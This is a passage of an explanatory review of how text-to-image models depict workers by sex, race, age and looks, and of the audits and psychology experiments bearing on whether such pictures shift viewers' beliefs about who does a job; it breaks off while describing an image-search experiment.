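# How occupational stereotypes in AI-generated images affect public perception, and why that may cause harm

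## What representational harm means and how a picture is supposed to cause it

Text-to-image models are AI systems that turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. People use them to illustrate news stories, textbooks and advertisements, and many of the pictures show people at work. A prompt such as "a nurse at work" does not specify the person's sex or race, but a picture has to depict them, so the model fills them in from patterns in its training data. It often draws the same sort of person again and again. Researchers worry that such pictures spread occupational stereotypes, which are shared beliefs about what kind of person does or suits a given job, and that these beliefs cause harm.

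In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), Raza, Powers and colleagues gave the model Stable Diffusion XL Turbo the prompt "A CEO in an office" ten times and asked annotators to label the results. All the chief executives were men, and all those the annotators could label Asian, Black or white were white. Ten tries at "A nurse at work" produced only women, again all white. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 behaved differently. It drew women for 70 percent of its chief executives and 30 percent of its nurses, and most of the people it drew for both jobs looked Asian. But the stereotyped pattern is fairly common. In Gupta and Brown's *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), at least 97 percent of the "programmers" drawn by each of four versions of Stable Diffusion were male, compared with 78 percent of real programmers in the United States. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), the image generator Midjourney drew a woman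 for only 11 of 67 job titles.

### Two kinds of harm

The usual terms for these harms come from *The Problem With Bias*, which Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented in 2017 at SIGCIS, a conference on the history of computing. It distinguishes allocative harm, which occurs when a machine learning system denies a group a resource or opportunity such as a job or a loan, from representational harm, which comes from how a system depicts a group, for example by stereotyping, demeaning or omitting it. Software that screens out women's job applications does allocative harm. An image generator doesn't decide who gets hired, so any harm it does to women's employment must come from its effect on the people who see its pictures.

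Crawford presented the distinction to a much larger audience that December, in a keynote at the machine-learning conference NIPS that Gizmodo reported on. According to a summary by the technology publisher Packt Hub, Crawford described allocation as immediate and easy to count, since a bank either grants a mortgage or refuses it, while representation works slowly, through attitudes and beliefs, and is harder to track. The summary also describes representational harm as the root of allocative harm, a strong causal claim that has been associated with the term ever since.

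Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) later divided representational harm more finely. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, they identified four types of harm in image tagging, where software attaches words to a photograph, roughly the reverse of image generation.

- **Reifying** a social group means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed, as software does when it claims to read a person's gender from a face.
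- **Stereotyping** covers the tagger that labels women doctors as nurses.
- **Demeaning** a group suggests that its members deserve less respect. The notorious case is Google Photos, which tagged a picture of Black people as gorillas.
- **Erasing** is a failure to recognise a group, or the things bound up with its identity.

A set of ten images of chief executives that shows only men is an example of stereotyping. It is arguably also an example of erasure, because it leaves out women who run companies.

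Katzman and colleagues hold that representational harm affects a group's standing in society and therefore harms all its members. A generated picture often depicts no real individual who could be harmed. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) points out that software cannot misgender the person in a generated image, because no such person exists. "The people depicted" therefore has to mean the real members of the group, such as women who are or want to be surgeons.

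In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) criticize writers on AI for using "harm" to mean sometimes what a system does and sometimes what happens as a result. To separate the two, they draw on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished between the words of an utterance, the act a speaker performs with them, and the effects. For example, a speaker can use the words "Can you pass the salt?" to make a request, and one effect is that someone passes the salt. In this scheme, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are acts that a system performs, and the representational harm is the resulting entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy.

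Corvi and colleagues also define the types of representational harm more tightly than earlier work did. A stereotyping act treats the members of a group as alike and as different from other people, and it treats a trait as a sign that someone truly belongs to the group. A demeaning act disempowers a group by setting it apart, without treating a trait as a sign of belonging. An erasing act flattens socially important differences. They class reification, previously a separate type, as a consequence of the other three.

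Corvi and colleagues say that a system entrenches a hierarchy as soon as it reproduces it in an output. If that is right, part of the harm occurs before anyone sees the picture, and no experiment on viewers could provide evidence against it. Experiments can look for changes in what people believe or feel, which may come at once or later. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) emphasizes these effects on people's psychological states, such as how they understand their own identity and how much stress they feel.

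The speech-act scheme is also limited here because Corvi and colleagues built it for language and apply it to one output at a time, though they expect it to extend further with some adaptation. The stereotype that surgeons are men appears only across many pictures, because a single picture of a male surgeon misrepresents nobody. Audits of image generators therefore rely mostly on counts. Katzman and colleagues include such counts among their measures of harm, but warn that a count alone does not show which type of harm the researcher had in mind.

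*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of 172 works in computing, adds three kinds of harm to the original two: harms from systems that work badly for some groups, harms between people, and harms to society at large. The original two matter most for pictures of workers, because the dispute is about whether one leads to the other.

### The argument, step by step

Papers on image generators rarely set the causal argument out in full. Assembled from its usual parts, it runs as follows.

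1. **Skewed pictures.** Asked for a job, a generator shows one group more often than the real workforce would warrant, or shows it in a better light.
2. **Exposure.** People see these pictures, on their own screens or in lessons, advertisements and the news.
3. **Changed minds.** Viewers come to believe what the pictures suggest, or to associate the job with the group automatically.
4. **Changed conduct.** A viewer who hires or promotes treats candidates differently. A viewer who is choosing a career rules some jobs out.
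5. **Unequal outcomes.** Over many such decisions, one group ends up with fewer of the good jobs and less of the pay.
6. **New skewed data.** Pictures of that workforce, along with the generated pictures themselves, go into the training of later models, and the process starts again.

Exposure and changed minds involve only the people who view the images. Changed conduct can harm members of the groups depicted in two ways. A recruiter who has seen the images may pass over a woman who has never seen one, or a girl who has seen them may give up on engineering herself. Unequal outcomes and new data arise at the level of society, so researchers cannot observe them by showing pictures to volunteers for ten minutes.

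An effect can shrink as it passes along a long chain. If each link passed on 30 percent of a change to the next, to take an illustrative figure, less than 3 percent would be left after three links (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). But participants in a laboratory experiment see a handful of pictures once, while real viewers may see thousands, and a feedback loop could build up an effect that starts small. A weak or strong result at a single link is therefore not enough to settle the whole argument.

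Images could change a viewer's beliefs about how common a group is in an occupation ("most surgeons are men") or how suited the group is to it ("men make better surgeons"). The first belief is correct in the United States, where women make up 22 percent of surgeons, according to government statistics cited by Gupta and Brown. Counting surgeons could not establish the second. Ten pictures of male surgeons are therefore poor evidence for the first belief and no evidence for the second. A viewer may still infer the second from the first, thinking that if nearly all surgeons are men, there must be a reason. Whether viewers do this is an open empirical question, and a study that only asks people to guess percentages cannot answer it. Corvi and colleagues draw a related distinction between statements that a group *is* a certain way and statements that it *should* be.

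Some pictures may suggest more directly who is suited to a job. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that specify the person's sex, so the prompts set the number of women. In its examples, the male vet examines the dog and the male engineer works at the machine, while the women in the same jobs smile or pose for the camera. Counting the men and women would not reveal this difference.

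### How psychologists measure the links

A stereotype is a belief about a group that circulates in a culture, while prejudice is a negative feeling towards the group. Amodio and Devine (2006) emphasize this difference in *Stereotyping and Evaluation in Implicit Race Bias*, where they found that white students' scores on tests of stereotyping and prejudice were uncorrelated. Someone can also know a stereotype without believing it. Stereotype activation occurs when a stereotype comes to mind automatically, whether or not the person believes it.

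Explicit bias is the bias people report when researchers ask them about it. It is easy to measure, but people can easily hide it. Implicit bias is an automatic association between a group and a trait. Dovidio, Kawakami and Gaertner (2002) describe implicit attitudes as evaluations triggered by the mere presence of their object, often without the person's full awareness or control. Because people may be unable to report these associations, researchers infer them from behaviour, most often with the Implicit Association Test (IAT).

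The IAT is a timed sorting task. In the version that Sim, Brigham and colleagues, in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, used, words appear one at a time and the participant sorts each with one of two keys. Some words stand for men or women ("he", "she"), others for brilliance or friendliness ("genius", "outgoing"). In one round, male words and brilliance words share a key. In another, female words and brilliance words share it. Someone who links brilliance with men will be faster in the first round. The score, called D, expresses the difference in speed:

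D = (average time with the unexpected pairing − average time with the expected pairing) ÷ standard deviation of the times

The standard deviation measures how widely the times spread. If a participant averages 800 milliseconds with the unexpected pairing and 700 with the expected one, and the standard deviation is 250, D is 0.4. A D of zero means the two averages are the same. Amodio and Devine scored each mistake as that round's average time for correct answers plus a penalty of 600 milliseconds, so careless participants gained nothing by rushing. Psychologists disagree about how well the scores predict what people do.

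D describes one person, while an effect size compares groups, such as people who saw stereotyped pictures and people who saw neutral ones. The most common effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, but these differences are more modest than they sound. At a d of 0.2, a random person from the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random person from the other group about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ. At 0.5, the figure is 64 percent.

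A study with several groups and a dozen questions also allows many comparisons, and a few will look impressive by chance. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, so readers can check whether the headline result is the one the researchers set out to test.

### What stands behind the usual citation

The claim that these pictures harm viewers generally appears in the introductions of papers about something else. Gupta and Brown write that skewed pictures can reinforce stereotypes "at scale", but cite no source. Chakraborty and colleagues give two references for the statement that the people in generated pictures "shape what viewers learn about who does what". *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives one reference for the claim that users may unknowingly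 internalise stereotypes from search results or AI outputs, which further entrenches inequality.

Raza and colleagues make a typical claim when they write that pictures of male chief executives and female nurses reinforce old stereotypes and "can shape public perceptions in ways that exacerbate inequity". Their sentence covers most of the proposed chain from picture to unequal outcome, but neither of the two works it cites tested how pictures of workers affect people.

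*Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) examines five collections of photographs, questions and answers that developers use to train software to answer questions about images. Questions about men were about twice as common as questions about women, and in one collection "skateboarding" was the answer 835 times for men and 60 times for women. This is useful evidence about skewed data, but Hirota and colleagues ran no experiment on viewers, so it isn't evidence about public perceptions.

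The second paper, by Amodio and Devine, did study people. Its participants were three groups of American psychology students, with 151 in the first study, which enrolled only white students, 36 in the second and 21 with complete data in the third. Sorting tasks measured the students' automatic associations, using faces of Black and white men with neutral expressions as the only pictures. In the second study, the students judged an essay by a Black student. Those with a stronger automatic link between race and intellect rated the writer as lazier, less honest and less intelligent; a score one standard deviation higher on the sorting task went with ratings about 0.4 more negative. In the third, students with a stronger link expected a Black partner to do worse on academic tests and better on trivia, and those with more negative automatic feelings chose a seat further from the partner's belongings.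 These results are evidence about how associations relate to conduct, but they come from very small samples and concern race rather than jobs. They cannot show that pictures create the associations, because Amodio and Devine measured associations the students already had and did not try to change them.

Sim and colleagues point to better evidence from two earlier studies, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) and Guilbeault and colleagues (2024), in which people saw image search results for occupations. They then ran three experiments of their own, with 1,881 participants and pictures of workers generated by Stable Diffusion.

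## How generated pictures of workers differ from the workforce

Researchers audit an image generator by giving it the same job prompt many times, labeling the apparent sex and race of the person in each picture, and counting the results. Because the people pictured are not real, the labels record only how they look to an observer, which is also the only thing about them that could influence a viewer.

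### The amplification gap

Gupta and Brown compare their counts with employment statistics by calculating an amplification gap, in percentage points:

amplification gap = group's share of the pictures − group's share of the workforce

A negative gap means the group appears less often in the pictures than among people who do the job. In spring 2024, Sim and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) to generate 100 faces for each of 12 jobs, labelled them with Amazon's image-recognition service and checked the labels by eye. The table compares three of their counts with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

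| Job | Women in SDXL pictures | Women in US workforce | Amplification gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 2% | 20.3% | −18.3 points |
| Scientist | 10% | 48% | −38 points |
| Nurse | 95% | 87.3% | +7.7 points |

The gap for nurses is positive because women make up a larger share of the nurses in the pictures than of real nurses. Men are about one in eight real nurses but only 2 of the 100 in the pictures. In all three jobs, the pictures are closer to the stereotype than the workforce is. Amazon's service labelled six of the pictured software developers as neither men nor women, but counting all six as women would still leave a gap of −12.3 points.

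The gap in percentage points doesn't show how much the pictures shrink women's share relative to its actual size. The gap for scientists is twice the gap for software developers, but the pictures shrink women's share about fivefold for scientists and tenfold for developers. Underrepresentation can also produce only a small gap in jobs with very few women. Women are 4 percent of US construction workers, so a model that never draws a woman in that job scores only −4.

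### Exaggerating a real imbalance

Image generators often show the majority group in a job as nearly the whole workforce. *Beyond the Prompt* (Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on five hospital jobs. The researchers generated 15,000 portraits and labelled them all by hand. All six models drew every nurse as a woman. Five drew 92 to 100 percent of their surgeons as men, although women are 17 percent of surgeons in the United Kingdom and 22 percent in the United States. The three newest models, all from 2025, drew no women among their combined 1,500 surgeons. The sixth model, FLUX.1-dev from Black Forest Labs, drew 77 percent of its surgeons as women.

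The Midjourney pictures in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, published in October 2026, fit the same pattern. Midjourney drew a woman for 11 of the 67 job titles, or 16 percent, while women are 47 percent of employed people in the United States. The 11 jobs include nurse, hairdresser, florist and flight attendant. Official figures exist for eight of them, and women are the majority in all of those except newscaster. Because there is only one picture per job title, the data cannot be used to measure the gap between the pictures and the workforce for any particular job.

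Exaggeration was common in earlier models too. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, compared generated images of 43 jobs with US workforce statistics. The share of women was within five percentage points of the real figure for eight jobs in DALL·E 2 and seven in the first Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion showed too many women as pilots and police officers, which is the opposite of the stereotype.

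Some generators come much closer to reality, so making pictures from text does not have to produce large exaggerations. *The Digital Mirror* (Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, 2025) sorted jobs into five groups by the share of their Finnish workers who are women, and analysed about 300 pictures from a generator called Ideogram. Women were 98 percent of the workers pictured in jobs where they hold over 90 percent of real posts, 48 percent in balanced jobs, and 8 percent in jobs where they hold under 10 percent. Their shares in the other two groups also fell within the real range. An audit of DALL-E, *Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers*, reports a sex-diversity score equivalent to about 32 percent women, compared with 37 percent of US physicians.

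### Putting men in jobs that women mostly hold

Some audits find that image generators draw too many men in almost every kind of job. If the generators only exaggerated real imbalances, they would also draw too many women in mostly female jobs, such as librarian. In Gupta and Brown's 8,000 pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion, 76.4 percent of the workers were men. Women's share of US workers averages about half across the 20 jobs they tested, so pictures that matched the workforce would show about half men.

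The average gap for women was −27.1 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5, −27.6 in version 2.1, −31.2 in SDXL and −20.4 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The gap widened up to SDXL and then narrowed, although the difference between the first two versions could be due to chance. The newest version was more skewed than the earlier ones for some jobs, such as pilots, 98 percent of whom were men, compared with between 80 and 88 percent in the earlier versions.

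In ten jobs traditionally associated with women, such as nurse, librarian and hair stylist, men hold about 19 percent of posts on average, but 57.6 percent of the generated pictures showed men. This looks like a male default, a tendency to generate a man unless the prompt points strongly to a woman. A preference for the stereotype cannot explain the result, because it would favor pictures of women.

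Gupta and Brown report that 40 percent of SDXL's nurses were men, but this figure depends on DeepFace, the free face-analysis program that labelled the pictures. Vandewiele and colleagues found no men among 500 SDXL nurses, and Sim and colleagues found two in 100. DeepFace probably mislabelled many women as men. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested the program on faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 whose sex the prompt had specified. DeepFace labelled 99.6 percent of the men correctly but only 51.1 percent of the women. Another program, FairFace, scored 98.9 percent for men and 96.8 percent for women.

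An error that lopsided could by itself produce much of a male default. At those rates, DeepFace would label 49 of 100 female nurses as men. Gupta and Brown's figure for nurses in the same version of Stable Diffusion is 41. Correcting for the error in all their pictures from that version would raise women's share from 23 to about 44 percent and cut the average gap from nearly 28 points to about 6.

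The true error was probably smaller. Half of the prompts that described a trait in Doh and colleagues' test asked for someone "unattractive", "unintelligent" or the like, and women's faces made from such prompts were especially likely to be mislabelled. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that DeepFace classified sex with 92.7 percent accuracy for faces from two newer models, compared with over 99 percent for FairFace. Gupta and Brown checked 50 of their pictures by eye and disagreed with DeepFace on only two, whereas the worst error rate would have produced around ten disagreements. Even so, 57.6 percent is likely too high.

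Other audits that did not use DeepFace still find a male default in some models. Leppälampi and colleagues labelled their pictures by hand. In those they made with DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT, women were 47 percent of the workers in jobs where they hold over 90 percent of posts in Finland, and 9 percent in jobs where they hold 60 to 90 percent. For *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) made 10,000 SDXL pictures for each of 32 jobs and labelled them with their own program, which was 100 percent accurate on sex in a test on SDXL faces. Women were 99 percent of the nurses but 35 percent of the teachers, about 44 points below their 79 percent share of elementary and middle school teachers in the United States. The comparison is rough because "teacher" also covers secondary schools, but including them could not plausibly close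 the gap. SDXL seems to exaggerate the sex imbalance in some jobs and apply a male default to others.

### Age, expression and looks

The smiling women in Chakraborty and colleagues' examples fit a wider pattern. In the 602 pictures that Leppälampi and colleagues analysed, 72.9 percent of the women were smiling, compared with 29.5 percent of the men. This could be partly because the women more often had caring or service jobs, where people are expected to smile. But in Ideogram's pictures of jobs that women mostly hold, 82 percent of the women smiled, compared with only half of the men.

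The women also showed fewer signs of age than the men. Wrinkles or grey hair appeared on 30 percent of the men and 16 percent of the women, and only four of the 192 women had any grey hair. When Leppälampi and colleagues asked Ideogram for professors and students in various subjects, 70 percent of the professors and 55 percent of the students were men. Pooling the two groups would make the gender split look fairly balanced and hide the difference in rank.

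*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few audits to cover current image generators. It tested 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. The prompts named a sex, an ethnic group or nationality and sometimes one of eight jobs, so the audit cannot show which sex a model draws when the prompt doesn't specify one. On a seven-point scale of attractiveness, 550 American adults gave photographs of real people an average of 3.1. Faces from each of the 23 generators with enough pictures to compare averaged between 0.34 and 2.06 points higher, though the prompts never mentioned looks.

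Scores from automated programs suggested that the difference had shrunk in later releases, but the human ratings did not. For Midjourney, the difference in human ratings grew from 0.97 points in version 6 to 1.62 in version 8. In almost every model, the programs also gave higher scores to faces from prompts for white people than to faces from prompts for Black people. Because such programs can be racially biased themselves, Alvero and colleagues also ran them on photographs and found a much smaller racial difference.

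### Race

AlDahoul and colleagues provide the largest set of counts by race, covering generated pictures of 32 jobs. White people were the largest group in most of the jobs, and made up 91 percent of television presenters, 82 percent of salespeople and 81 percent of accountants. Black people were 88 percent of security guards and 54 percent of cleaners. Asian people were 92 percent of sushi chefs and almost none of the accountants, geologists and firefighters.

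AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that SDXL tends to draw prestigious, well-paid workers as white. Its images of security guards and cleaners fit that conclusion, but its images of some other jobs do not. Black people were also 57 percent of the soldiers it drew, 52 percent of the musicians and half of the firefighters, and white people were only 28 percent of the computer engineers. Stereotypes about particular jobs seem to matter as well as prestige.

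These figures are shares of pictures. AlDahoul and colleagues did not compare them with the racial make-up of each job, so they are not amplification gaps. That comparison can greatly change how skewed a figure looks. SDXL's doctors were 62 percent white and 6 percent Black, close to the 64 percent and 5.7 percent for US physicians cited in *Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers*. The pictures differ from the real profession elsewhere, perhaps in the 23 percent that the program labelled Middle Eastern, a category that many official statistics do not use.

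Race is also harder to label than sex. Human raters labelled 1,200 pictures of hospital executives for *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* (2025), and they disagreed about sex once and about ethnicity 176 times. Still, some differences between generators are too large for labelling errors to explain. The raters labelled 94.5 percent of the executives generated by DALL-E as white, compared with 75 percent of those from Midjourney and 51.5 percent of those from Google's Imagen.

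Generated pictures can also make members of a group look alike. AlDahoul and colleagues found that SDXL depicted nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional dress. A count by race would miss this similarity, because the pictures would still count towards diversity.

The mix of people in SDXL's training images does not fully explain these differences. AlDahoul and colleagues examined a sample of about 89,000 of those images and found roughly equal numbers of men and women, but when they asked SDXL for "a photo of a person", 65 percent of the people it generated were men. White people made up 63 percent of the sample but 47 percent of SDXL's output.

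### Why audits disagree

Labelling errors explain some conflicts between audits, but small changes to a prompt can matter as much. In Vandewiele and colleagues' tests, 67 percent of the surgeons FLUX generated were men when the prompt asked for a "corporate portrait", and 5 percent when it asked for a "beautiful portrait". The same change in wording cut the share of men among Stable Diffusion 3.5's paramedics from 94 to 21 percent. The wording made little difference to images from Qwen-Image, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

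Using a job title in the prompt affects the gender of the worker shown. Midjourney generated men for 82 percent of jobs when the prompt named the job ("portrait of a doctor") and for 66 percent when it described the work ("someone who helps people in hospital"). When the work was described instead, thirteen jobs switched from a man to a woman, among them architect, astronaut and firefighter, and two switched the other way. The language of the prompt can also matter. *BAFIS* (2026), an audit in English and German, found more gender bias with English prompts.

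The same model can give opposite results depending on how people access it. Leppälampi and colleagues used DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT in spring 2024, and 87 percent of the workers in their pictures were men. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, used it through OpenAI's programming interface and made 50 pictures for each of 30 jobs. Most of the workers pictured were women in 28 of those jobs, including 82 percent of the surgeons and 73 percent of the pilots. The share of women among the pictured pilots was 67 percentage points higher than among real airline pilots, about 6 percent of whom are women.

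Hammad and Sowah could see that OpenAI's software rewrote each prompt before the model received it. "A Doctor" became a long description of a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic, and adding an instruction not to modify the prompt made no difference. The rewriting probably accounts for much of the contrast with the ChatGPT pictures, if the two services handled prompts differently at the time. A company can change who appears in the pictures overnight by changing how its software rewrites prompts, without changing the model, so an audit of a commercial service may go out of date just as fast.

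Small samples also make these results less certain. Gupta and Brown used OpenAI's GPT-image-1 to generate 20 pictures for each of five jobs. Men made up 80 percent of the programmers pictured, a smaller share than in any version of Stable Diffusion, but with so few pictures the margin of error can reach 20 points either way.

Despite these conflicts, the best-supported finding is that several popular models draw nurses almost always as women, and surgeons and programmers overwhelmingly as men. How strongly models default to men in other jobs is much less certain. Most of the counts come from models released between 2022 and 2025. There is little evidence on 2026 models, so these counts may not describe what people see now.

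### What should the pictures be compared with?

An amplification gap measures generated pictures against the real workforce, but that is only one possible standard, and others lead to different conclusions. For example, women are 77 percent of the surgeons in FLUX's images. That is 55 percentage points too high if the pictures should match the US workforce, and 27 points too high if they should show equal numbers of men and women. Someone who wants pictures to contradict the stereotype would consider it a success.

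The argument for matching generated pictures to the real workforce is that people who use them to judge how many women work as surgeons will get roughly the right idea, and a publisher can defend the pictures as accurate. This standard also limits how far a company can apply its own preferences, because the target comes from public statistics.

The measured difference between pictures and the workforce depends on which country's employment figures are used and how occupations are defined. *BAFIS* found no overall increase in bias relative to German employment figures, unlike earlier audits that compared pictures with US figures. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (29 percent women in the United States) or a maid (89 percent), and Gupta and Brown used an average of 46 percent. The 48 percent figure for scientists covers a range from about 20 percent in physics to about 75 percent in psychology.

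Meta's Emu may already adjust its pictures to the user's country. When Hammad and Sowah used a Pakistani phone number to ask it for pictures of a politician, 86 percent contained a Pakistani flag, and when they used a Ghanaian number, the flags were Ghanaian. Meta has not confirmed that it uses such information.

A more basic difficulty is that people see only a few pictures at a time. If a generator matched the workforce and drew 20.3 percent of software developers as women, a user who asked for four pictures would still get four men about 40 percent of the time (0.797⁴ ≈ 0.40). With SDXL, which draws women 2 percent of the time, the figure is 92 percent. Matching the workforce over thousands of pictures would be a big improvement, but many users would still see only men.

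If a generator drew men and women equally often, only about 6 percent of users who requested four pictures of a surgeon would get four men. Supporters of equal shares can argue that a prompt for "a surgeon" is a request to see what a surgeon could look like, and that women are as able as men to do the job. Equal shares also avoid using the results of past discrimination as a model for new pictures.

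Pictures that show men and women equally often in a job can give a false impression of its current workforce. Someone who sees as many female as male pilots may conclude that aviation has no gender imbalance to fix. Equality is also harder to define for race than for sex. AlDahoul and colleagues built a version of SDXL that aimed to draw each of six racial groups equally often, about 17 percent each, but those shares don't match any particular country's workforce. Their method can aim for other shares, so whoever uses it has to choose the standard.

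A generator could deliberately reverse stereotypes by showing mostly women as engineers and mostly men as nurses. The argument for this is that viewers have already seen years of stereotyped pictures, so balanced ones may be too weak to counteract them. The evidence that reversal affects viewers this way is mixed, as reversed pictures lowered automatic bias in only two of Sim and colleagues' three experiments. Reversal is also the least accurate option, and viewers who notice it may stop trusting the pictures.

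In February 2024, Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to make pictures of people after an outcry over pictures of Black men as Nazis. Hammad and Sowah see the episode as a case of "overdoing" inclusion in response to criticism of bias. The pictures did not show ordinary jobs, but they reveal a weakness in any fixed rule. When a prompt refers to a particular time and place, the natural comparison is with the people who were there, not with today's workforce or equal shares of each group. Gemini still could not draw people when Hammad and Sowah ran their tests, so they had to leave it out.

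Sim and colleagues asked 525 American adults which policy they preferred, in February 2025.

| Preferred policy for pictures of workers | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Match the real numbers of women and men | 44% |
| Show equal numbers | 32.4% |
| It doesn't matter | 18.3% |
| Show more women than men to help reduce inequality | 4% |
| Exaggerate the real differences | 1.3% |

Accuracy was the most common choice, but not of a majority. Hardly anyone chose exaggeration, which many generators produce. The low support for reversal is harder to interpret because the option mentioned only "more women than men in different professions". Some people who would also welcome more male nurses may have found it one-sided.

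The answers also depended on what people had just seen. Before the survey, some participants had looked at generated pictures of objects, some at balanced pictures of workers and some at reversed ones. Women who had seen only objects most often chose accuracy, while women in the other two groups most often chose equal shares. Most men chose accuracy whichever pictures they had seen.

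## How pictures change beliefs about who does a job

Most people don't know what share of surgeons or software developers are women, so they guess from the examples they remember, such as a surgeon who treated a relative, the cast of a hospital drama or a photograph in the news. Generated pictures can add to those examples. A generator that nearly always draws surgeons as men could therefore lower people's estimates of how many surgeons are women.

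### Guessing from examples

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this kind of guessing the availability heuristic in *Availability* (1973). People who use it judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, participants listened to lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the sexes swapped. Of the 99 people who then judged whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

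The heuristic usually works, because common things tend to be easy to remember. It fails when the examples are skewed and the person doesn't correct for that. In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett showed participants a videotaped interview with a supposed prison guard, who came across as either humane or callous. The interview changed participants' views of prison guards in general, even when the researchers had told them that this guard was highly unusual. Similarly, people may treat an AI-generated picture of a surgeon as an example of what surgeons look like, even when they know a computer made it up.

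The communication researcher George Gerbner proposed in his cultivation theory that heavy television viewers gradually come to think the real world resembles the one on screen. American television was full of police officers and detectives, and in one early survey, heavy viewers were more likely than light viewers to overestimate the share of working men employed in law enforcement.

The average effect is small. In *Two Decades of Cultivation Research* (1997), Morgan and Shanahan pooled the available studies and found a correlation of 0.09 between how much television people watched and how closely their beliefs matched what it showed. In *Television, Continuity, and Change* (2021), Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan covered five decades of research and found a correlation of about 0.11. A correlation of 0.1 is equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.2 and means that viewing accounts for about 1 percent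 of the variation in people's answers.

Most of these studies are surveys, so they cannot show that television caused the beliefs. Heavy viewers also differ from light viewers in age, education and free time. In 1980, the sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed survey data that Gerbner's team had used and found that controlling for several of these differences at once removed most of the association between viewing and beliefs.

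People can discount what they have seen on television, but they seem to need a reminder to do so. In *The Effects of Television Consumption on Social Perceptions*, Shrum, Wyer and O'Guinn (1998) asked some participants about their viewing habits before asking them to estimate how common various things were. Among those participants, heavy viewers' answers were no more television-like than light viewers' answers. The difference appeared only when nothing had prompted people to think about where their examples came from.

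### Why pictures may matter more than words

Writers can describe a worker without mentioning the person's sex, as in "The doctor administered the test", an example from *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024). A photograph of the same scene would normally show whether the doctor looked like a man or a woman. The paper also cites research showing that people remember pictures better than words, so they should recall pictures more easily when they guess who does a job.

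Researchers collected the top 100 Google Images results for each of 3,495 kinds of people, from "doctor" to "neighbour", and had human coders label the gender of the faces. For 685 occupations, they also had official US workforce figures. On a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the average was 0.08 in the workforce and 0.15 in the pictures, or about 54 and 57.5 percent men. The same occupations averaged zero in a large collection of news text, where the score measured how closely each job title was associated with male or female words. Because the text score is not a share of people, the comparison between the pictures and the workforce is more reliable than the one between the pictures and the text.

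A picture can also leave a person's sex unclear, by showing only hands or a figure from behind, but viewers may still assume one. Kay, Matuszek and Munson asked people to label image search results for *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), and had to drop "firefighter" because the labellers disagreed so often. Most of the pictures were dark silhouettes in uniform, which some labellers still often marked as men.

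### A worked illustration

How far a few pictures should shift a viewer's belief depends on how firmly the viewer holds it and how much weight they give the pictures. In an invented example, a viewer believes that 40 percent of a profession are women, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from 20 remembered cases, 8 of them women. The viewer then sees six pictures of men in that profession. If each picture counts as a full case, women are now 8 of 26 cases, and the estimate falls to about 31 percent. If each counts as a tenth of a case, women are 8 of 20.6 cases, and the estimate falls only to about 39 percent.

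The general formula is:

new estimate = (N × p + w × k) ÷ (N + w × n)

Here N is the number of remembered cases the old belief counts as, p is the old estimate, n is the number of pictures, k is the number of those pictures that show women, and w is the weight of each picture compared with a remembered case.

Discounting each picture protects the viewer less as the pictures accumulate. If each picture counts as a tenth of a case, sixty pictures of men lower the estimate to 31 percent, just as six do at full weight. A careful viewer would discount further, because sixty pictures from one model all reflect the same training and add little information about the profession beyond the first few.

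People who know little about a job should also be easier to influence. If someone's belief that 40 percent of the workers are women carries only as much weight as two observed cases, six pictures of men would lower the estimate to 10 percent if each picture counted as a full case, and to 31 percent even if each counted as a tenth of one. Pictures of actuaries or geologists might therefore change beliefs more than pictures of teachers, whom nearly everyone has met.

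### Experiments with image search

An early experiment by Kay, Matuszek and Munson shows roughly how much weight people give to pictures. They first asked American participants what percentage of workers in various jobs were women. They also asked about each job's prestige, growth and typical education, to make the purpose less obvious. Two weeks later, the participants saw eight search results for the same job. The researchers had altered the mix of men and women, so a set might show only men, only women, equal numbers or the real proportions. The participants chose one picture to illustrate the job in a business presentation, then answered the original questions again.

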